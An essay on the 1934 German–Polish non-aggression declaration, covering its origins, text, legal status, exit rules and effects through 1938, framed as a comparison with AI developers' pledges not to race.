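# Non-aggression pledges between rivals: the German–Polish declaration of 1934 and AI developers' promises not to race

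## Why Poland and Germany signed in 1934, and the question it raises for AI developers

On 26 January 1934 the German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, and the Polish envoy in Berlin, Józef Lipski, signed a declaration in which their governments promised not to use force against each other for ten years. The two countries had been on bad terms since Poland regained its independence in 1918, and Germany had never accepted its new eastern border. Less than a year before the signing, Lipski's predecessor in Berlin had told a German diplomat that war was close. Germany renounced the declaration in April 1939 and invaded Poland that September.

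The declaration was in substance a non-aggression pact, in which states promise not to attack each other. Such a pact offers less than an alliance, in which states promise to help each other in war, or a guarantee, in which a third party promises to defend a state if somebody attacks it. No third party guaranteed the German–Polish promise, so the case raises the general question of whether a promise between rivals can bind them when nobody else enforces it.

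A promise can bind in two senses. It binds legally when it creates a duty in law, even if no one can enforce it. It binds in practice when it changes what a party does. A promise can bind in one sense but not the other, as when a government breaks a valid treaty once its army is ready, or an understanding with no legal force keeps two armies apart for years. Restraint in practice is hard to establish because it depends on what a party would have done without the promise. If a state is too weak to attack, the fact that it doesn't attack is no evidence that its promise held it back. The motives of the two governments therefore matter as much as the text they signed.

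The same question arises for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The worry is that they will race, developing AI faster than they think prudent because rivals may get ahead. Developers have responded with pledges not to race, to slow down, or to pause (temporarily stop training or releasing more capable models). Each company knows when it makes such a pledge that it may fall behind if it alone keeps it. The comparison is imperfect because companies, unlike Germany and Poland, are subject to governments and courts that could hold them to their word. But a pledge that no law requires rests mainly on the company's own word, and a rival's models can improve quickly, as German military strength grew after 1934.

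### How Poland's outside support weakened

Poland's main protection in the 1920s was its 1921 alliance with France. If Germany attacked Poland, the French army was to advance into the north German plain from the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that Allied troops occupied under the Treaty of Versailles. Germany would then have to fight on two fronts.

The Locarno treaties of 1925 undermined this plan. Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common borders, and Britain and Italy guaranteed those borders against attack from either side. Nobody gave a similar assurance for Germany's border with Poland. Under the western guarantee, a French advance into Germany on Poland's behalf could now bring France into conflict with Britain and Italy. France then gave up its forward position. In 1929 it began building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its own frontier, and in 1930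 its troops left the Rhineland, five years ahead of the Versailles timetable. Because France now planned to wait behind its fortifications, its army could do little to help Poland, on the far side of Germany.

Germany was meanwhile putting economic pressure on Poland. In 1925 about 40 per cent of Polish foreign trade was with Germany, and the Polish part of Upper Silesia sold half its coal there. When Poland's trade privileges under the Versailles settlement ran out that year, Germany stopped buying the coal and raised its customs duties. Poland replied with duties of its own, and the customs war lasted until March 1934. Poland took only 4 to 5 per cent of German exports, so Germany could withstand the dispute far better than Poland could. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, had not set out to start the customs war, but he saw a use for Polish weakness. He wrote to his ambassador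 in London that a border settlement should wait until Poland's "economic and financial distress" had become extreme.

Two further developments made the Polish government doubt that the Western powers would defend the existing order. In December 1932 those powers conceded in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, which Versailles had denied it. Then, in March 1933, the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini proposed a Four-Power Pact, under which Britain, France, Italy and Germany would manage Europe's disputes among themselves. *Poland and the Origins of the Second World War* (Kornat, 2021) describes the pact as a way to make controlled concessions to aggressive states in the name of peace. Poland was not one of the four and expected the concessions to be made at its expense. Józef Beck, the Polish foreign minister, told the French ambassador that if anyone violated a square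 metre of Polish territory, "Ambassadors will stop talking and artillery will take the stage."

France won over its other eastern allies, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, by assuring them that no border could change without the consent of all the parties, but Poland continued to object. The four powers signed the pact in July 1933, but it never came into force. It still affected Polish thinking afterwards, because Poland had seen that its ally France was willing to discuss borders with Germany without Poland present.

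### The Westerplatte crisis and the story of a preventive war

Adolf Hitler became German chancellor on 30 January 1933, and within weeks there was a crisis in Danzig (now Gdańsk). Danzig was a mostly German port that the Treaty of Versailles had made a free city under the League of Nations, with special rights for Poland. Kozon (2015) describes the events in *Sanacja's Foreign Policy and the Second Polish Republic, 1926-1935*. In an interview with a London newspaper, Hitler called the Polish Corridor, the strip of Polish land between East Prussia and the rest of Germany, a "hideous injustice to Germany." Three days later, on 15 February, the Danzig authorities cancelled a 1923 agreement that let Poland keep its own harbour police detachment in the city.

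Marshal Józef Piłsudski, who had effectively ruled Poland since a coup in 1926, responded by reinforcing the small Polish garrison on Westerplatte, at the entrance to the harbour. The naval transport *Wilja* landed 120 soldiers there on 6 March. Poland justified the landing by citing rumours that German paramilitary groups were about to seize the city. Britain and France condemned the landing, but the League pressed Danzig to restore the harbour police, and Poland agreed to withdraw the reinforcements. Kozon adds that Hitler was uneasy about Polish intentions and ordered Nazi party bodies to stop agitating against Poland in Danzig.

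Some historians see Westerplatte as part of a larger plan. They say Piłsudski wanted France to join him in a preventive war against Germany before it could rearm, and that he turned to Hitler only when the French declined. *The German-Polish Non-Aggression Pact of 1934*, a legal and historical overview, treats the proposal to France as fact. *The Polish Blitz, More than a Mere Footnote to History* (2009) goes further and argues that Western appeasement doomed the plan and forced Poland into the pact. The idea still has supporters. Rockoff (2025) reports that the historian Zimmerman believes Piłsudski would have used force when German troops re-entered the Rhineland in 1936, had he lived until then.

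The supposed plan had a legal pretext. Article 213 of the Treaty of Versailles allowed the Allies to investigate German armaments, and if Hitler refused an investigation, France could reoccupy the Rhineland while Poland took Danzig and East Prussia. The evidence that Piłsudski meant to do this consists largely of private missions to Paris, which Kozon reconstructs:

- In January 1933, before Hitler took office, Jerzy Potocki travelled to Paris to test French reactions to German rearmament. He found no interest.
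- Days after the Westerplatte landing, Colonel Bolesław Wieniawa-Długoszowski went to find out whether French officers would support a joint mobilisation. He did not manage to see any of the top commanders.

According to a former aide, Piłsudski drafted a decree in April for a special government in case of war with Germany. 35,000 soldiers in full combat gear, who had just come from the East Prussian border, paraded before him in Vilna on 21 April.

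One reason to doubt the story is that nobody has found the proposal itself. Joseph Paul-Boncour, then the French foreign minister, later denied ever meeting Potocki, and the historian Piotr Wandycz noted that neither the French nor the Polish diplomatic archives contain evidence of an offer. Rumours of one appeared in Paris in late October 1933, but they came from the Polish embassy when Warsaw was already in contact with Berlin. On this reading, Poland used the rumours to push Germany towards an agreement that left its alliance with France intact. But Kozon writes that in early May 1933 Beck informed Polish missions abroad that the latest approach to Germany "cancels the plans for a preventive war." The message implies that plans of some kind existed, though it does not show that Poland ever put them to France.

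It seems likely, then, that Piłsudski sounded out the French and was content for the Germans to notice. We can't know whether he would have gone to war, but the threat was believable because Germany in 1933 was in no condition to fight, and Piłsudski knew it. Polish strength therefore helped persuade Hitler to negotiate. This matters for judging what the promise achieved on its own once Poland had become weaker relative to Germany.

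### From the first talks to the signature

The first serious contact came on 2 May 1933, when the Polish envoy Alfred Wysocki met Hitler in Berlin. Hitler said that he did not intend to violate existing treaties and that he rejected German arguments against the existence of a Polish state. On 17 May he told the Reichstag that Germany was ready to join any solemn non-aggression pact. At a second meeting with Wysocki in July, he said he had ordered his party in Danzig to end its quarrels with Warsaw.

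Piłsudski wanted to know whether this government would last before he negotiated with it, and in September he had Beck study the question. Beck concluded that the new regime had the character of a revolutionary movement, that it would want calm abroad while it changed Germany at home, and that Hitler, as an Austrian, did not share the traditional Prussian hostility to Poland. Beck saw this as an exceptional opportunity. In Geneva on 25 September he met Neurath and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who told him that direct understandings between states would do more for peace than the League could.

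On 14 October Germany withdrew from the League of Nations and the disarmament conference in Geneva. The withdrawal alarmed much of Europe, and Piłsudski made one more inquiry in Paris before going further with Berlin. According to Kozon, Piłsudski's emissary Ludwik Morstin asked the French general Maxime Weygand whether France would mobilise if Germany attacked Poland on any part of its frontier and, if so, whether it would place all of its forces on the German border. Weygand referred the questions to his government, then replied that France would not order a general mobilisation and that Poland could expect only material aid.

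Lipski, who had replaced Wysocki, saw Hitler on 15 November. He said that Poland based its security on direct relations with other states and on cooperation through the League, and that Germany had taken away part of that security by leaving the League. He asked how Hitler proposed to make up for the loss. Hitler replied that he regarded Poland as an outpost against Asia and suggested that the two countries exclude war from their relations.

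A report from Berlin the next day, published in the Otago Daily Times as *Non-Aggression Pact* (1933), stated that the two countries had signed no pact and had only exchanged views in a friendly way, on subjects including trade and German minorities in Poland. Later that month Hans-Adolf von Moltke, the German envoy in Warsaw, spoke with Piłsudski about German–Polish relations. The Soviet Union was following events closely. Kovalsky (1933), in *Letter from TASS correspondent in Warsaw I. Kovalsky*, described the conversation to a senior party official in Moscow, and Stalin marked the letter for his own archive. Germany supplied a draft, the Polish government accepted it in principle, and the negotiators settled the wording quickly in January. The two countries signed the declaration about ten weeks after Lipski's interview with Hitler.

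Newspapers welcomed the result. The Evening Star's *Non-Aggression Pact* (1934) said that an "eastern Locarno" at last existed, if only provisionally. The comparison was generous, because Britain and Italy had promised at Locarno to act against whichever side broke the peace, while no outside power made any commitment in 1934.

### Why each side signed

Kornat argues that Poland had no rational alternative to signing. France had become weaker, the great powers had shown an interest in settling border questions among themselves, and Germany was offering ten years of peace without demanding land in return. In 1928 and 1929 Stresemann had wanted Poland to cancel its alliance with France in exchange for an arbitration treaty, but Hitler did not insist on this.

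The agreement also fitted Piłsudski's wider policy. Poland had signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1932, and he wanted acceptable relations with both neighbours and an alliance with neither. The Polish-American historian Anna Cienciala, writing about this "policy of equilibrium" in 1975, cited his repeated refusals to join Germany in an alliance against the Soviet Union as evidence that he meant it. Beck recalled that Piłsudski saw the agreement as "a serious political declaration rather than as a juridical instrument" and cared more about basic rules of conduct than about the details of the text. According to Wandycz, neither man expected it to hold for long.

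Gaul (2020), in *Pod fałszywym sztandarem „naszej cywilizacji” w obronie Zachodu*, argues that Hitler wanted quiet on the eastern border while he built up the armed forces he needed for his later plans, which included conquering territory in the East. In Gaul's view, the deception succeeded and Piłsudski's supporters held false hopes. The agreement also served Germany's more immediate aims by reducing its isolation after the break with the League and ending talk of a preventive war. According to the historian Gerhard Weinberg, it also signalled that the French alliances around Germany were weakening, especially because the two governments had negotiated in secret.

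Historians disagree about who took the initiative. Kornat credits Piłsudski, while German scholars tend to credit German diplomats with the idea of settling relations by treaty. The record of 1933 gives some support to both views, since Lipski asked for compensation and Hitler proposed its form.

The dispute over who gained more from the agreement is older and more heated. August Zaleski, Beck's predecessor as foreign minister, said in 1941 that the Germans had benefited from the start and that Poland had had no use for the pact. Most historians, Kornat reports, also believe that Poland gave up too much and Germany gained more. Some even held Poland partly responsible for the Second World War because it had signed. Rak (2019), in *Józef Piłsudski’s policy of maintaining the European status quo*, rejects that charge, arguing that Piłsudski was trying to preserve the existing order in Europe.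 Much of this disagreement disappears once the questions are separated. Germany can have gained more from the agreement even though Poland had no better option. Holding Poland partly responsible for the war requires evidence that it intended to help Germany overturn the European order, and Piłsudski's refusals to join Germany against the Soviet Union are evidence against that intent.

Poland kept its alliance with France in 1934, and Germany accepted that Poland's existing commitments were compatible with the declaration. The French still reacted badly. Poland had kept France informed during the early talks in 1933 but had told it little about the last stage, and French critics began to ask whether Poland was still a reliable ally.

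## What the declaration said and whether it was legally binding

The two governments made the one-page declaration in German and Polish, and only those versions are originals. WW2DB's *No. 1* (1934) reproduces the common English translation, which comes from the British Foreign Office's *The British War Blue Book* (1939), a collection of documents on the outbreak of the war. The Polish text appears with Poland's ratification papers in Radio Kraków's *Deklaracja z Niemcami o niestosowaniu przemocy warunkiem pokoju w Europie*. The English and Polish versions differ by one word that became important in 1939.

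### The promises in the text

The governments began by announcing a new phase in their relations, based on "a direct understanding between State and State." Neurath and Goebbels had urged this approach on Beck, and it kept the League of Nations out of the matter.

Germany and Poland then adopted the principles of the Pact of Paris of 27 August 1928, better known as the Kellogg–Briand Pact, as the basis of their relations. In that treaty, they and the other members had renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The declaration's stated purpose was to "define more exactly" how those principles applied between the two countries.

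In the next clause, each government stated that its existing commitments to other states did not conflict with the declaration and were not affected by it. This protected Poland's 1921 alliance with France. The English translation puts no time limit on these commitments, but the Polish text has the word *dotychczas*, "until now", so the clause covered only commitments made by 1934. It neither protected nor forbade later alliances. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, had held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. On that principle, Poland and Germany remained free to make new alliances, provided that these did not require them to break the declaration.

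The governments also excluded questions that international law treated as the internal affairs of one state. Koniecko (2021), in *Polsko-niemiecki pakt o nieagresji z 1934 r*, reads this as a ban on interfering in each other's domestic affairs, but the wording only removes such questions from the declaration's scope. The exclusion did not cover Danzig, because the city belonged to neither country.

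The two governments announced their intention to negotiate directly over disputes. If negotiation failed, they would look for another peaceful method "on the basis of mutual agreement", and they could still use procedures from other agreements in force between them. The most important of these agreements was an arbitration treaty from the Locarno settlement of 1925. As Koniecko describes it, that treaty allowed for diplomacy, an arbitral tribunal or the Permanent Court. It also set up a five-member conciliation commission. Each side appointed one member, and together they chose the other three from different third countries.

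The two governments then made their central promise: "In no circumstances, however, will they proceed to the application of force" to decide a dispute. The promise applied even if every peaceful method failed. It did not cover threats of force or economic pressure such as the customs war.

### The earliest lawful exit

The declaration required ratification, the formal step by which a state confirms that it accepts a treaty. President Ignacy Mościcki signed Poland's ratification on 15 February 1934, pledging that Poland would observe the declaration without fail, and the prime minister and Beck countersigned it. The governments exchanged ratifications in Warsaw on 24 February, and Poland published the text in its official gazette.

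The ten years ran from the day of the exchange, not from the signature in January, so the first term was due to end on 24 February 1944. A government that wanted to leave then had to denounce the declaration, or give formal notice of ending it, by 24 August 1943, six months before. If neither did, the declaration would continue indefinitely, and either side could leave at any time on six months' notice.

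The declaration had no provision for leaving during its first ten years. The Polish government pointed this out in a May 1939 memorandum, reproduced in WW2DB's *No. 14 & 16* (1939), writing that the pact ran for ten years "without any possibility of denunciation during that time." Hitler renounced the declaration on 28 April 1939, almost four years and ten months before the earliest exit date, in February 1944. Even if his government's note of that day counted as early notice, it could not have ended the declaration before that date, so Germany needed some other legal ground for leaving at once.

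### What the text left out

The declaration's largest omission was a settlement of the border. Germany promised not to use force to settle its disputes with Poland, but it did not accept the border or give up its claim to change it. No clause required Germany to end its propaganda for "revision" of the border, though *The Times* of London concluded that the treaty must mean this, as the Evening Star reported three days after the signing. Koniecko argues that the declaration only postponed the most serious dispute between the two countries and left Germany a way to regain the lost territories.

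The text also lacked most of the machinery that might have helped one side hold the other to its word:

- Neither country could inspect the other's forces. Poland had to rely on its own intelligence to learn whether Germany was preparing an attack.
- The declaration did not require arbitration. The 1925 treaty remained available, but its provisions for a binding ruling applied to disputes about existing legal rights. A German demand for new territory was a demand to change those rights, and a court could not grant it by applying the law.
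- No third state guaranteed the promise.
- The governments set no penalty for breaking it, such as sanctions or the loss of some other benefit.

None of these omissions settles whether the declaration was legally binding, since many valid treaties have no inspectors, guarantors or penalties.

### Whether a "declaration" can be a treaty

According to Koniecko, the German foreign ministry proposed a declaration instead of a formal, precise treaty. German diplomats worried that a pact might imply recognition of the border with Poland. Koniecko concludes that the two sides chose the lowest rank of international agreement and filled it with very general, almost courteous, provisions.

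That may describe the political tone accurately, but under international law an agreement's title does not determine its legal force. Only nine months before the signing, the Permanent Court had ruled on a far less formal promise in the *Eastern Greenland* case between Denmark and Norway. In July 1919 Denmark's envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark wanted other countries to accept its sovereignty over the whole of Greenland. Ihlen replied orally a few days later that Norway would make no difficulties, and he kept a note of his answer. In 1931 Norway nevertheless proclaimed its sovereignty over part of the eastern coast. The judges ruled in April 1933 that a reply of this kind, from a foreign minister on a matter within his responsibilities, "is binding upon the country to which the Minister belongs." They found that Ihlen's reply obliged Norway not to contest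 Danish sovereignty, and so not to occupy any part of Greenland, although they did not treat it as a full recognition of that sovereignty.

If a foreign minister could bind his country in conversation, the title "declaration" could hardly stop a written text from being binding. In two later cases, the International Court of Justice, which replaced the Permanent Court after the Second World War, explained how judges decide such questions.

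The *Aegean Sea* case of 1978 concerned a joint communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued in Brussels in 1975. Nobody had signed or initialled it. It said that the International Court should resolve their dispute over the continental shelf, the seabed beyond their coasts, and Greece argued that this allowed it to bring the case alone. The informal format did not decide the matter, because the judges knew of no rule that prevented a communiqué from being an international agreement. Greece lost on this point because the judges found, from the wording and the circumstances in which the two leaders had drawn it up, that the leaders had not committed themselves to let one side go to court without the other.

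*Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) concerned whether the signed minutes of a meeting were legally binding. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes in Doha about how to settle a territorial dispute. Bahrain later said the minutes were only a record of talks, and its foreign minister said he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. The judges held that the minutes created legal rights and duties because they listed commitments the parties had accepted. They saw no need to examine what the minister had privately intended, since he had signed a text recording his government's commitments.

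The text was fairly clear that it created obligations, so Piłsudski's private view of the declaration as more political than legal carries little weight. Some passages are soft, such as those where the governments say they are "convinced" their relations will develop fruitfully or announce an "intention" to settle questions directly. But the renunciation of force is a definite undertaking. The governments also required ratification, set a fixed term and laid down a procedure for notice, which would be odd in a text that either side could lawfully drop the next day.

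Germany and Poland did not disclaim legal obligations in their declaration, as states can do when they want to avoid them. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, thirty-five states made political promises about security in Europe and signalled that the document was not a treaty by stating that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as one.

Germany's later conduct also suggests that the declaration was legally binding. Its memorandum of 28 April 1939 described the principles of 1934 as "contained in a binding form." The German original, which the Max Planck Institute's law journal printed as *Notenwechsel über die deutsch-polnische Erklärung vom 26. Januar 1934* (1939), has the more explicit phrase *in vertraglich bindender Form*, "in contractually binding form". Germany accused Poland of breaking the declaration, even though Germany had good reason at that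 moment to call it a mere statement of goodwill.

The declaration also fits the modern definition of a treaty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, covers any written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation." The convention does not apply to earlier treaties, but on the question of titles it restated a principle that lawyers already accepted in 1934. By that standard the declaration was a treaty, legally binding from 24 February 1934. The definition is limited to states, so it does not settle the legal force of a company's pledge.

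### When a state may end a treaty early

The basic rule of treaty law is *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". A state may not leave simply because a treaty has become inconvenient. In London in 1871, after Russia had repudiated a ban on keeping warships in the Black Sea, the European powers declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. They then agreed to lift the ban, which gave Russia much of what it wanted. The rule is now in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, which also requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith.

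A treaty can end early if it has an exit clause or both sides agree. Two other grounds are especially relevant to 1934.

A party to a two-sided treaty may end or suspend it if the other party commits a material breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines such a breach as either a repudiation that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In the 1930s the principle had wide support, but its limits were unsettled. The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti wrote in a dissenting opinion in 1937 that it was so just and so universally recognised that it had to apply between states as well. It was less clear who decided whether a breach had occurred. Harvard scholars proposed in 1935 that a state should have to obtain a ruling from an international tribunal or other competent authority, but governments never adopted their draft. In 1939 Germany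 decided for itself, claiming that Poland's new agreement with Britain had voided the declaration.

Under the later Vienna Convention, a state that wants to end a treaty because of a breach must notify the other party and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. No general written rule required these steps in 1939, although the declaration itself committed both governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

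The other ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, which lawyers call *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus". Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations.

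The doctrine that changed conditions can end a treaty was much less settled in 1934 than it is now. France had relied on it in the *Free Zones* case, arguing that changed conditions had ended the customs-free zones that the treaties of 1815 had created around Geneva. The Permanent Court rejected the argument on the facts in 1932, because France had not shown that the zones depended on the conditions that had changed. The court left open how far the doctrine applied. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, has read the doctrine narrowly. In 1997 it refused to let Hungary use the doctrine to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia for dams on the Danube, even though communism had since collapsed in both countries.

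The doctrine is unlikely to cover a change in relative military strength. Germany's army grew enormously after 1934, but that did not transform its duty under the declaration, because refraining from attack required the same conduct as before. German rearmament was also foreseen and within Germany's control. It increased what Germany might gain by breaking its promise, but the law does not release a state from its obligations for that reason.

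### The separate duty under the Kellogg–Briand Pact

Even if Germany had found a valid ground for ending the declaration, it would have had no right to invade Poland. Both countries belonged to the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which had been in force since July 1929 and bound them regardless of what they agreed in 1934.

The pact had two operative articles. In the first, its members condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renounced war as an instrument of national policy towards one another. In the second, they agreed to seek to settle all disputes only by peaceful means. The pact had no expiry date and no exit clause. The International Law Association, a body of lawyers from many countries, concluded in 1934 that a member could not release itself by denouncing the pact or by failing to observe it. The association could not bind governments, but its reading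 fits the text, where nothing suggests that members expected to be able to leave.

In law, the declaration mainly made the two countries' existing obligations under the Kellogg–Briand Pact more precise. The pact's first article concerned "war", and governments could argue that fighting without a declaration of war was something else. Japan avoided declaring war when it seized Manchuria in 1931. The second article arguably closed that gap, but Germany and Poland made the point explicit by renouncing "force". They also created a direct obligation to each other, which either could invoke without involving the pact's other members.

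The pact also had weaknesses. It provided no court and no sanctions. It did not mention self-defence, but the United States had assured other governments in 1928 that each kept that right and could judge for itself when circumstances required it, so an aggressor could easily claim to be defending itself. The preamble did attach one consequence to a breach: a member that resorted to war "should be denied the benefits furnished by this treaty." Poland relied on this passage in its memorandum of May 1939. It argued that, because the two countries had based their relations on the pact's principles, the declaration would stop binding Poland if Germany went to war in violation of the pact. This reading is reasonable, since it would be strange if Poland had to remain peaceful towards Germany after Germany had broken the rule on which their agreement rested.

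Germany's renunciation of the declaration in April 1939 could at most have removed one of its two duties not to attack Poland. Its duty under the Kellogg–Briand Pact was still in force when German troops crossed the border in September, even though Japan and Italy had by then violated the pact and kept what they had seized. The prosecution at Nuremberg later invoked the pact and the declaration together (transcript of 4 December 1945, PHDN 1945).

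## What the declaration changed between 1934 and 1938

### Less hostility between the two governments

The first results were economic. During the January talks Poland had obtained a German promise to accept a quota of Polish coal, and in March 1934 the two governments ended the customs war. Trade recovered only in part, and Germany's share of Polish trade never returned to its 1925 level of 40 per cent. During the dispute Poland had found new customers in Scandinavia and had built the port of Gdynia to reach them.

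In February 1934 officials of the two countries also agreed to curb hostile propaganda in newspapers, radio and films. The German government controlled its press, so it could stop the attacks on Poland quickly and resume them just as quickly. According to Kornat, Hitler suspended the campaign against Poland for a few years but did not end it.

German leaders stopped contesting the border in public, although they had not recognised it. *The Times* even wrote that Germany had voluntarily accepted its eastern frontiers for at least ten years, according to Press Association's *Germany and Poland*, a telegraphed report from the week of the signing. German leaders also reassured Poland in private. In August 1936 Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's choice for ambassador to London, told the Polish deputy foreign minister, Jan Szembek, that no one wanted to violate Danzig's charter. Six months later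 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told Marshal Edward Śmigły-Rydz, who had succeeded Piłsudski as commander of the Polish army, "We do not want the corridor." In November 1937 Hitler told Lipski that the status of Danzig would not change.

Beck could also take disputes over Danzig straight to Berlin instead of going through the League of Nations. This helped in the summer of 1935, after Danzig devalued its currency and imposed exchange controls. Poland responded with customs rules that diverted trade away from the port, and the Danzig authorities then opened their border to duty-free goods from Germany. Two years earlier, Poland had sent troops to Westerplatte over a smaller dispute. This time Berlin backed a compromise, and Poland and Danzig settled in August.

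### Time for German rearmament

When Hitler took office, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and aircraft. On 3 February 1933 he told his generals that the years of rebuilding would be the most dangerous. He said that if France had real statesmen, it would attack, presumably with its eastern allies, rather than give Germany time. Poland was the largest of those allies, so an agreement with it made such an attack less likely.

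The German army had grown to roughly 240,000 men by the autumn of 1934, while the government still denied that it was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1935 the government revealed that it had an air force, and on 16 March it announced conscription and a peacetime army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. Britain, France and Italy protested but did nothing to stop it. Conscription also gave Germany a growing reserve of trained men, which the old professional army had lacked.

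Military spending rose even faster. Estimates differ because the government hid part of the cost by paying arms manufacturers with bills drawn on a shell company. One widely used set of figures, which includes those bills, runs as follows:

| Year | German military spending (billion Reichsmarks) | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 1.9 | 3% |
| 1934 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 1935 | 6.0 | 8% |
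| 1936 | 10.8 | 13% |
| 1937 | 11.7 | 13% |
| 1938 | 17.2 | 17% |

On 10 November 1938, in a private speech in Munich, Hitler told several hundred German journalists and publishers that circumstances had forced him to talk for decades about almost nothing but peace. He said he had been able to give the country the arms it needed for each next step only by stressing Germany's desire for peace. He did not single out the declaration, but it was his government's first major agreement, and he had used it abroad as proof of his good intentions.

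It is harder to say how much of this time Germany owed to the declaration. The best opportunity to stop German rearmament by force came on 7 March 1936, when German troops entered the Rhineland, which Versailles had demilitarised. That afternoon Beck told the French ambassador, Léon Noël, that Poland would honour the alliance if France used force. The Polish ambassador in Paris repeated the offer two days later. France appealed to the League instead. Kornat adds that Beck was convinced that France would not act and took an ambiguous line in public to avoid a break with Germany, so he risked little by making the offer. Even so, nothing suggests that the declaration kept France from using force. French reluctance to fight probably gave Germany more time than the declaration did.

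### Poland between Berlin and Paris

Piłsudski believed that France had taken Poland for granted and would value it more if Poland had its own policy toward Germany. Some evidence suggests he was right. After visiting Warsaw in April 1934, Louis Barthou, the French foreign minister, told a parliamentary committee that France had perhaps not always appreciated Poland's real strength. Beck claimed in January 1936 that the agreement had made France value Poland more.

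The most concrete gain came that September, when France agreed at Rambouillet to lend Poland 2 billion francs for defence, the largest foreign loan Poland received between the wars. France had first offered 1 billion, all tied to purchases of military equipment, and Poland had asked for 3 billion. They settled on 2 billion, half of it in cash and with no political conditions. The loan was not due to the declaration alone. After the Rhineland crisis, French commanders increasingly saw that they could not create an eastern front against Germany without Poland, so France would have had reason to lend anyway.

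Poland's relations with France also suffered over the Eastern Pact, a 1934 proposal by France and the Soviet Union under which the states of central and eastern Europe would guarantee one another's security. Germany and Poland both refused to take part. Piłsudski and Beck feared that the pact would replace the French alliance with dependence on the Soviet Union, whose army would have to cross Poland to fight Germany. Kornat argues that joining without Germany would also have annulled the declaration. France went ahead without Poland and signed a mutual assistance treaty with the Soviet Union in May 1935.

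The Franco-Polish alliance of 1921 formally remained in force, but the French and Polish general staffs drew up no joint plan for a war with Germany. In a study completed at the end of 1937, General Tadeusz Kutrzeba and Colonel Stefan Mossor concluded that the alliance would help Poland only if France attacked beyond its own borders within six to eight weeks of a German invasion, which they doubted it would do.

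This left Poland with a strong interest in preserving the German agreement. *Polish foreign policy in the 1930s*, an overview from IPN, Poland's state institute for historical research, explains that if the quarrel with Germany became an international question while Britain and France were making concessions to Hitler, other powers might negotiate over Poland's territory. The Four-Power Pact had already raised this danger in 1933.

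### Rumours of a secret protocol

The declaration also changed what other governments expected of Poland, and some of these expectations were false. The British government was generally pleased, because it thought a dangerous quarrel had ended. The Czechoslovak foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, had met Beck only four days before Poland announced the agreement. He called the agreement a stab in the back and told the British envoy in Prague that Poland deserved another partition.

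Rumors soon spread that Germany and Poland had added a secret protocol, usually one directed against the Soviet Union. Well-placed Soviet and French officials did not believe them. Vladimir Antonov-Ovseyenko, the Soviet envoy in Warsaw, reported to Moscow two days after the signing that the agreement was not anti-Soviet. In February the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, told the American ambassador that he did not think it contained secret clauses. Barthou told the French parliamentary committee that no secret agreement existed.

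These denials did not restore trust. Kornat writes that Soviet leaders rejected Antonov-Ovseyenko's reading, and that Litvinov was sure Germany and Poland were discussing a joint attack on the Soviet Union if it went to war with Japan. In May 1934 Poland tried to reassure Moscow by extending the two countries' non-aggression pact to the end of 1945. But the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top policymaking committee, had already decided in March to change its approach to Poland because it thought its efforts to improve relations had achieved too little. In France the rumours encouraged the view that Poland wanted to change Europe's borders.

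The story was still circulating in 2009, when Russia's foreign intelligence service released a file in which an unidentified Soviet agent reported that Poland had secretly promised to stay neutral if Germany attacked the Soviet Union. The Polish historian Mariusz Wołos replied that nothing similar had ever turned up in German archives.

### What Poland did with the time

On 7 March 1934 Piłsudski told a closed meeting of former Polish prime ministers that good relations with Germany and the Soviet Union would not last, and he gave the two non-aggression agreements no more than four years. Germany presented its demands over Danzig in October 1938, about seven months after the end of that period.

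Piłsudski was less sure which neighbour would become dangerous first. In May 1934 Beck and Szembek answered a questionnaire from him, saying the Soviet Union was the likelier threat for the next three or four years but that they expected Germany to be the likelier one after that. At a conference of senior officers that November, two of them argued that the Soviet Union "could be" the first main threat but Germany "will be". Most of those present disagreed, and so did Piłsudski. He thought the Soviet state was built around its army, and he expected to find fewer allies against it than against Germany.

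This judgment shaped Polish war planning. Staff officers gave priority to Plan W, for a defensive war in the east, and finished it in 1938. In 1935 Śmigły-Rydz had called for studies of a war with Germany. In June 1936 he told Szembek, correctly, that German arms were "directed against us", that the German army needed two or three years to be fully ready, and that a war would start over Danzig. But serious work on Plan Z, for a war with Germany, did not begin until 1938.

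Poland did rearm. In 1936 it adopted a six-year programme to modernise its army, and soon afterwards it began building a new industrial district in the centre of the country, farther from the German border. But the programme was due to finish in 1942, and Poland was far poorer than Germany. Poland's regular defence budget was about 800 million zlotys a year, less than 400 million Reichsmarks at the official exchange rate. Even if Poland had used the four years perfectly, it would have been further behind Germany in 1938 than in 1934.

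The Polish government more consistently refused German offers of joint action against the Soviet Union. Göring raised the idea on several winter visits between 1935 and 1938. In February 1938 he told Śmigły-Rydz that the Soviets would be easy to defeat and that Germany and Poland had identical interests against them. Poland also declined to join the Anti-Comintern Pact, which Germany and Japan had signed in 1936 against the international communist movement. Kornat reports that no Polish diplomatic document shows interest in gaining eastern territory through cooperation with Germany.

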